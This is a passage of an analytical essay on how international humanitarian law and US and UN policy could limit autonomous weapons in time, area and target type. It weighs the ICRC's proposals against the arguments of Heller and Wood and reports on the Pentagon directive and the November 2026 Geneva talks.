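where f is the share of civilian vehicles that the software mistakes for targets, ρ is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre at the start, A is the search area, q is the number that enter per hour, and T is the time in hours.

An area of 10 square kilometres might contain 20 civilian vehicles, with another 60 arriving every hour. If the software mistakes 1% of them for targets, a two-hour search leads to an average of 1.4 wrongful strikes, and a ten-minute search to 0.3. A limit on the number of strikes caps the damage from each launch, but an army can launch many weapons.

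The figure is zero only when no civilians are present, and then it is zero for any value of f. This is a considerable advantage, because makers rarely publish f and it changes with distance and weather.

The area also has to stay empty throughout the search. To be sure that it will, the user has to know what is on the roads within the distance of its edge that a vehicle could travel in that time. At 60 kilometres an hour, that distance is one kilometre for a one-minute search and 60 kilometres for an hour-long one. Without a time limit, a commander could hardly ever verify that an area would remain free of civilians.

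### At sea, at the front and on an evacuation road

The limits work best at sea. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of one type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, goes further and argues that no civilian vessel could reasonably be mistaken for a combat vessel. A navy can often track the shipping around an area of open ocean, but it would have to look well beyond that area because a merchant ship at 15 knots covers about 56 kilometres in two hours. In a busy strait, it would probably find civilians already in the area. A status error is possible even in open water, since a ship can surrender by lowering its flag, as Wood mentions, and a weapon that relies on sonar would not detect this.

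Suppose an army sends a weapon to search three square kilometres of front line for armoured vehicles for ten minutes, with an operator watching, and the last civilians left the area months ago. The danger to buses is close to zero. But an armoured ambulance could still be mistaken for a target because it has the hull of an armoured personnel carrier, a type of vehicle on the ICRC's list of objects that are military by nature. The ambulance's crew are soldiers, so checking the area for civilians would not alert a commander to this risk.

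The limit on surroundings might still protect the ambulance if read strictly. The ICRC defines a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective, and an army ambulance on medical duty is not a military objective. But few commanders are likely to count a green armoured vehicle full of soldiers as a civilian object. A treaty could make the protection explicit by naming medical vehicles alongside civilians. Armies would resist this, because almost all active front lines have ambulances.

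The risk of hitting an ambulance also grows with the number of strikes. If one in ten armoured vehicles is an ambulance that the weapon cannot tell from the rest, a single strike has a 10% chance of hitting an ambulance. Five strikes on independently selected vehicles have a 41% chance of hitting at least one.

The limits would make the most difference on an evacuation road. Suppose 400 civilian vehicles an hour are leaving a town alongside retreating troops. Software that mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for military ones would produce four false targets an hour. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for soldiers' utility trucks could attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The limit on targets would keep lorries and pickups out of the target profile, and the limit on surroundings would rule out using the weapon on such a road at all.

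An enemy could exploit this rule by driving tanks among the buses, but it would protect the tanks only from autonomous weapons. A person could still select and attack a tank if the expected harm to the people around it was not excessive.

### Duties that already apply

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I already requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

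The second duty is to presume civilian status in case of doubt. Article 50 applies this to people, and Article 52 to objects that normally serve civilian purposes. The presumption covers a bus or an ambulance converted from a delivery van. It arguably does not cover an armoured ambulance, because armoured vehicles do not normally serve civilian purposes. Its crew depends on the duty to verify, which expressly includes checking whether a target has special protection.

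The third duty, also in Article 57, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target has special protection or is not a military objective. The ICRC regards the duties to verify and to cancel as customary law, which also binds countries that have not joined the protocol, such as the United States.

People are responsible for all three duties. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, and the answer determines when people must carry out their checks. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, the last moment at which a person can certainly influence the attack.

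### Calling off a weapon that has no link

The duty to cancel is hard to reconcile with a drone that cannot receive orders. Suppose such a drone will search for 20 minutes, and after three minutes an observer reports an ambulance in the area. The mistake is now apparent to the commander, who can do nothing about it for the remaining 17 minutes. Without an observer, the mistake would never become apparent to anyone. On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel would then never arise, which would give armies a reason to gather less information.

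The ICRC treats the choice of weapon as itself a precaution, so an army cannot excuse its failure to take another precaution by saying that the weapon it chose made that precaution impossible. If the army could feasibly use a weapon that someone can call off, the law may require it to do so. But a radio link may not be feasible close to a jammer. The army would then have to consider controlling the weapon through a fibre-optic cable, using a different weapon or not attacking.

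The ICRC wants weapons that nobody can call off to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon. States accepted a similar rule in 1907, requiring unanchored contact mines at sea to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A timer limits how long a mistake can last but cannot correct it, so a drone with a ten-minute timer can still attack an ambulance in the fourth minute.

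A designer could make the drone abort its attack unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue. The commander could then cancel the attack by switching off the signal, but the enemy could also stop it by jamming the signal. An army that removed the radio link because of jamming is unlikely to want this feature. Software that detects a red cross could also abort an attack, but the ICRC holds that technical features alone do not fulfil the duty to take precautions.

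An operator cannot recall a drone that has no communications link. Nobody can recall an ordinary artillery shell either, and the law does not ban shells, but a shell lands within a minute or so at a place the gunner chose, while a drone may search for an hour and find its own target. Thorough checks before launch can make up for the missing link if the search is short and the area is well observed, but not if the drone will search for a long time over a road in use.

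### The case against special limits

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Psychological research shows that bias, emotion and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in combat. Heller therefore thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers.

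The strikes that people decided on strongly support this argument. In Kabul, trained personnel watched an aid worker's car for eight hours and mistook ordinary errands for preparations to attack. Software does not get frightened or tired, and it has improved greatly since Heller wrote.

The Kabul strike also shows a weakness in the argument. A machine without information about the driver's job would have had no better grounds for sparing the car. If its makers had trained it to treat errands like the driver's as signs of a bomb, every copy would repeat the error. Heller's own description supports this reply, since it insists that autonomous weapons do not decide anything and only carry out rules that people have programmed. Human error then enters earlier, when people write the rules or choose the training data.

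Heller would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". If that means approving a weapon before armies use it, much would depend on the tests. Good tests can show how often a weapon mistakes a bus for a tank, but not whether a particular armoured vehicle will be carrying the wounded on a given day.

Wood makes the narrower legal argument that the principle of distinction, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, governs attacks, not weapons as such. In Wood's view, it limits how, when and where an army may use an autonomous weapon but cannot support a blanket ban. For example, using an anti-tank weapon that might mistake heavy construction vehicles for armoured vehicles could be unlawful near a building site. But it could also be lawful there if destroying the enemy's armoured vehicles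 was critical, no more discriminate weapon was available, and the expected harm to civilians was not excessive.

The ICRC reaches a different conclusion in a very similar case. It considers activating a weapon against troop carriers an indiscriminate attack where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The two positions differ on how to count a mistaken strike. Wood holds that only the person who deploys the weapon carries out an attack, and that its target is the armoured vehicles, so a wrecked bulldozer is incidental harm to be weighed against the military gain. The ICRC treats each strike on an object the weapon selects as a separate attack by the user, which has to be lawful by itself.

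Wood's best example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and the attacker may even have to choose it. Under the ICRC's proposal, the attacker could use the bomb but not the drone, and supporters of fixed limits need to justify that result.

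The attacker in this example may have a third choice, such as a drone whose operator selects each target. Under its view of precautions, the ICRC would favour that choice wherever it was feasible. The example also depends on the attacker having studied a single building and knowing how many people are inside. The commander of a weapon searching an evacuation road does not know how many vehicles will come or which of them will fit the target profile.

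The two sides partly agree. Wood accepts that a weapon without limits on time and area could gravely endanger large areas. The remaining dispute is over whether a treaty should fix the limits or commanders should set them for each attack. The ICRC argues that states disagree about what existing law requires and that a common rule would make it clear. The case for a fixed rule is strongest on roads, where commanders have the least information to judge by.

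### What the Pentagon requires

American policy leaves much of the decision about where and against what to use these weapons to commanders. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing, to give sufficient confidence in the weapon. The directive does not apply to mines, so a successor to the Hornet mine would probably fall outside it, even if the new mine selected vehicles by sound.

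"Appropriate levels" has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The United States said in 2016 that it had kept the wording flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. This flexibility is reasonable because a gun that shoots down missiles needs less human judgment for each shot than a drone over a road, but it also allows very different amounts of checking to count as appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Defense Department for keeping the ambiguous wording from the 2012 version.

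The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. The directive does not say how narrow a group must be, though Just Security suggests that "any armored vehicle" may be too broad. In its example, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one. An armoured ambulance could easily have driven into the area in those 20 minutes.

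The wording may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the text be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

The military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, points towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

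In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The finding is still concerning because a weapon's error rate can change when it is used in a new country, and only monitoring after deployment would reveal that.

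### The Geneva agreement of November 2026

International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that an expert group will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The group had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

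Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop" instead. The conference did not decide which weapons to prohibit and which only to regulate. No state has therefore committed in Geneva to keeping these weapons away from civilian traffic, or to using them only against objects that are military by nature.

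The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published before the conference, called for a binding protocol within a year. It blamed earlier delays largely on states that used the convention's consensus rule to block progress. Under that rule, either the United States or Russia could block a binding protocol. The other states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did for antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia have joined neither of those treaties.
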